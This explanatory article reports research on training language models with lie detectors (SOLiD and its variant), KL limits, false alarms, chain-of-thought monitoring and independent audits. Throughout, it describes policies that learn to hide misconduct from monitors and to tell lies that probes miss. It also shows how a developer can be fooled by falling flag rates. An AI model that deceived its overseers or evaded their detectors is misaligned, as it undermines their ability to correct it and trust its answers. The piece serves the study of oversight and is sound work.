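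Direct penalties from monitors have sometimes led models to conceal misconduct instead of stopping it. However, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), cited in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), found that a strong enough KL penalty or detector penalty prevents this.

### Using the detector only to label data

A middle course is to use the detector to select training examples for careful review, without making its score part of the reward. Cundy and Gleave call their version Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). Hollinsworth and colleagues tested it on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

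The main dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer, and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. Training has six steps.

1. The researchers train a linear probe to recognise deception from activations in the original model's middle layer, using examples with known labels.
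2. The probe scores both answers in each remaining pair and flags any above a threshold.
3. A trusted labeller judges the flagged answers, and a cheaper labeller, whom lies can fool, judges the rest.
4. The policy trains on the preferred answer from each pair with the ordinary next-token loss. The result is the reference model.
5. A reward model trains on the labelled pairs.
6. The policy trains by reinforcement learning against the reward model, while the software holds its KL divergence from the reference model near a target.

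The labellers are simulated. A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, a lie that the probe flags gets −1, and a lie that it misses gets 2. The software puts these numbers into the Bradley–Terry formula and draws the preferred answer at random, so a missed lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a flagged lie still beats it 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5%, but their formula also yields 12%.)

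Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that this doesn't remove the incentive to lie. If the probe catches a fraction $t$ of lies and the policy can't tell which ones, lying earns an average of

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t,$$

while honesty earns 1. Honesty is then the better choice whenever the probe catches more than a third of lies. But a policy that learns which lies get through can earn 2 every time, however high $t$ is.

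Whether the policy learns to evade the detector depends partly on how much it explores. DPO trains only on stored pairs, and in Cundy and Gleave's experiments it kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. GRPO trains on the policy's own samples, so the policy can find new lies that the reward model scores highly. Some of the GRPO policies lied more than 85% of the time, though others were honest when the detection rate or the KL penalty was high enough.

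A developer can train against a safety detector by accident. Cundy and Gleave note that this happens when human raters see a deception alarm while comparing answers, because the alarm influences their labels.

### Results at larger scale

At a 99% detection rate, undetected lies made up 34% of the 1-billion-parameter model's answers and 14% of the 405-billion-parameter model's. These figures are compatible with the detection rate because it is the share of lies in the dataset that the probe flagged, while they are shares of all the answers that the trained policies gave. The researchers also used the same detector threshold in all the final tests, regardless of the threshold used in labelling.

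Some of the remaining deception may come from the labels. Since a flagged lie still wins 12% of the time, the share of preferred answers that are lies is

$$0.12\,t + 0.73\,(1-t),$$

or about 12.5% at $t = 0.99$. That is close to the largest model's final rate. At a detection rate of 60%, the share would be 36%. The reference model trains on these answers before reinforcement learning begins, so it starts with some tendency to lie.

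Hollinsworth and colleagues regressed the final rate of undetected deception on the reference model's own rate and on how often the reward model scored an undetected lie above an honest answer. In 12 of 14 groups of experiments, they couldn't tell which had the larger effect, though some groups were too small for the test to show much. At detection rates of 90% or more, reinforcement learning brought the larger models' undetected deception below the reference model's level, which is the opposite of what widespread evasion would produce.

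The larger policies became more honest, apparently because their reference models lied less. This happened even though, at detection rates of 80% or less, the larger reward models more accurately learned the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies. Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters followed a similar but noisier trend.

The trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. The researchers tested each policy on 200 prompts and used GPT-4o to label answers as deceptive or not, and its labels matched human labels 86% of the time. But the trend was robust only at detection rates of at least 80%, and they ran few experiments at the largest size.

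GPT-4o could recognise every lie in the test without the probe, because each one contradicted or left out something in the background information. Developers may have no such check, and detectors are most valuable when they don't. It would then be much harder to find out whether the policy had become honest. The study also doesn't cover reasoning models or measure the effect of training on general ability.

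### Why the KL limit matters

The toy case shows why the amount of optimisation matters as well as the detector. A is now a truthful answer, B is a lie that the detector flags, and C is a lie that it misses. The study's rewards of 1, −1 and 2 replace the earlier scores. The reference probabilities are still 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so this detector catches two-thirds of the lies. The last column uses a detector that catches 99% of the lies, with their total probability still 0.3.

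| Policy | Flagged lies | Missed lies | All lies | All lies with the better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Target at $\beta = 2$ | 7.8% | 17.6% | 25.4% | 14.0% |
| Target at $\beta = 1$ | 2.7% | 27.2% | 29.9% | 6.5% |
| Target at $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.3% | 51.2% | 51.5% | 3.8% |

With the weaker detector, light training reduces lying a little. At $\beta = 1$, the model lies as often as it did before training, but the detector flags only 2.7% of answers instead of 20%. A developer who looked only at the flags would conclude that lying had fallen sevenfold. Stronger training makes lying more common than before training.

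Training can be useful over a much wider range of $\beta$ with the better detector. But at $\beta = 0.1$, even its target distribution consists almost entirely of missed lies, because their higher reward outweighs their rarity. Safe training therefore requires both a high detection rate and a limit on divergence.

Cundy and Gleave kept the penalty coefficient fixed during training. The same coefficient can produce different divergences in models of different sizes, so Hollinsworth and colleagues set a target divergence of 0.15 instead. Their software raises the coefficient when the measured divergence is too high and lowers it, down to a minimum, when the divergence is too low. For comparison, they cite Olmo 3, an open language model whose training ended at a divergence of 0.075. They also warn that very aggressive training might push the divergence well beyond 0.15, where their results may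 not hold.

### Penalising flagged answers and the cost of false alarms

SOLiD still needs trusted labellers for the flagged answers. A variant, SOLiD-Defer, gives every flagged answer a reward of −1 whether or not it is true, so the developer needs trusted labels only to train the probe. With either method, undetected deception was about 10% to 20% at detection rates of 90% or more, but the results varied widely at lower detection rates.

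The variant's weakness is that false alarms now penalise honest answers. If the probe flags a fraction $f$ of truthful answers, honesty earns an average of $1 - 2f$. Honesty still has the advantage at $f = 0.5$ and a detection rate of 99%, because it earns 0 while lying earns −0.97. The experimental results are consistent with this. In one set of experiments, the false-alarm rate for an 8-billion-parameter model reached roughly 50%, and the variant didn't increase deception.

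But a low rate of deception doesn't mean the policy is useful. Penalising half of all truthful answers could teach a policy to avoid certain subjects or adopt a particular style. Stylistic shortcuts appeared even in the standard experiments, where nearly every answer from the smallest Qwen model opened with "Unfortunately", though many of those answers were truthful.

False alarms became common when the probe's training examples didn't match the text it was applied to. When the two did match, the false-alarm rate at 90% detection was below 3% for models larger than 1 billion parameters. When a probe trained on other models' answers was applied to the policy's own answers, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers from the 8-billion-parameter model at high detection rates. Probes trained on a different dataset, MASK, flagged more than 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models at 90%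 detection.

In the study, half of the answers are lies by design. Lies are rarer in ordinary data, so false alarms make up a larger share of the answers sent to the trusted labeller. Suppose 5% of answers are lies and the probe catches 90% of them. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, it sends 7.4% of all answers to the labeller, and 61% of those are lies. With a false-alarm rate of 30%, it sends 33%, and only 14% of those are lies.

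A developer can spend less on labels by raising the probe's threshold, but then the probe misses more lies. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, detection ranged from about 35% with almost no false alarms to 99.8% with a false-alarm rate of 25%. At low detection rates, GRPO can produce dishonest policies, so saving on labels increases that risk. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend training the probe on examples that resemble the answers it will judge, including the policy's own answers if the policy trains on those.

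### What graders may see

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can train on the answer and keep the reasoning for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that the reasoning may reveal things, such as an intention to misbehave, that training rewards the model for leaving out of its answers.

OpenAI adopted this division in its guidelines on safety cases for training, published on 29 September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines advise developers to prevent automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it, and to tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Misconduct in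 the model's actions therefore affects the reward, while developers can still use its reasoning as a check.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, and OpenAI expects to revise them. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the document isn't proof that every training run already complies. thezvi praised the list but doubted that following all of it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced model.

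The rule makes the grader less effective, because a grader that can't see the reasoning will sometimes reward a cheat that the model openly described there. *CoT Monitoring* found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective at catching cheating than looking at actions and outputs alone. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning and alert people, who can then fix the task or remove the example, but this is slower than an automatic penalty.

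Developers can also break the rule by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models. It analysed the effects and found no clear loss of monitorability, or how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. These findings are reassuring about those runs, but they don't show that stronger or longer pressure on the reasoning would be harmless.

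Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not fully protect it, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales doesn't seem to reduce monitorability much. Because this could change, OpenAI tests for a decline in monitorability during training and again before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

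### A second detector for audit

A developer who trains against one detector can keep another for the final check. In the toy case, suppose a second detector catches 90% of lies, regardless of whether the first one catches them. It would flag 27% of answers both from the reference model and at $\beta = 1$, correctly showing that the training hasn't reduced lying. If it missed exactly the same lies as the first detector, it would show the same false improvement, from 20% to 2.7%.

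Like any held-out critic, the audit detector should have different blind spots from the first detector and should not be used in routine tuning. For example, a probe could help with labelling, while people investigate a sample of answers for the audit.

Even a detector that nobody has trained against needs a check on what it misses. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's cascade, in which an AI reviewer examines the activity that probes flag and a random 5% of what they don't flag. If one in 10,000 unflagged exchanges involved misconduct, a million of them would contain about 100 cases, and the sample would include about five. For its largest reinforcement-learning runs, OpenAI sends activity directly to the reviewer without using the probes.

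Outside auditors can provide a more independent check if the developer doesn't train against their tests. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal this. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.
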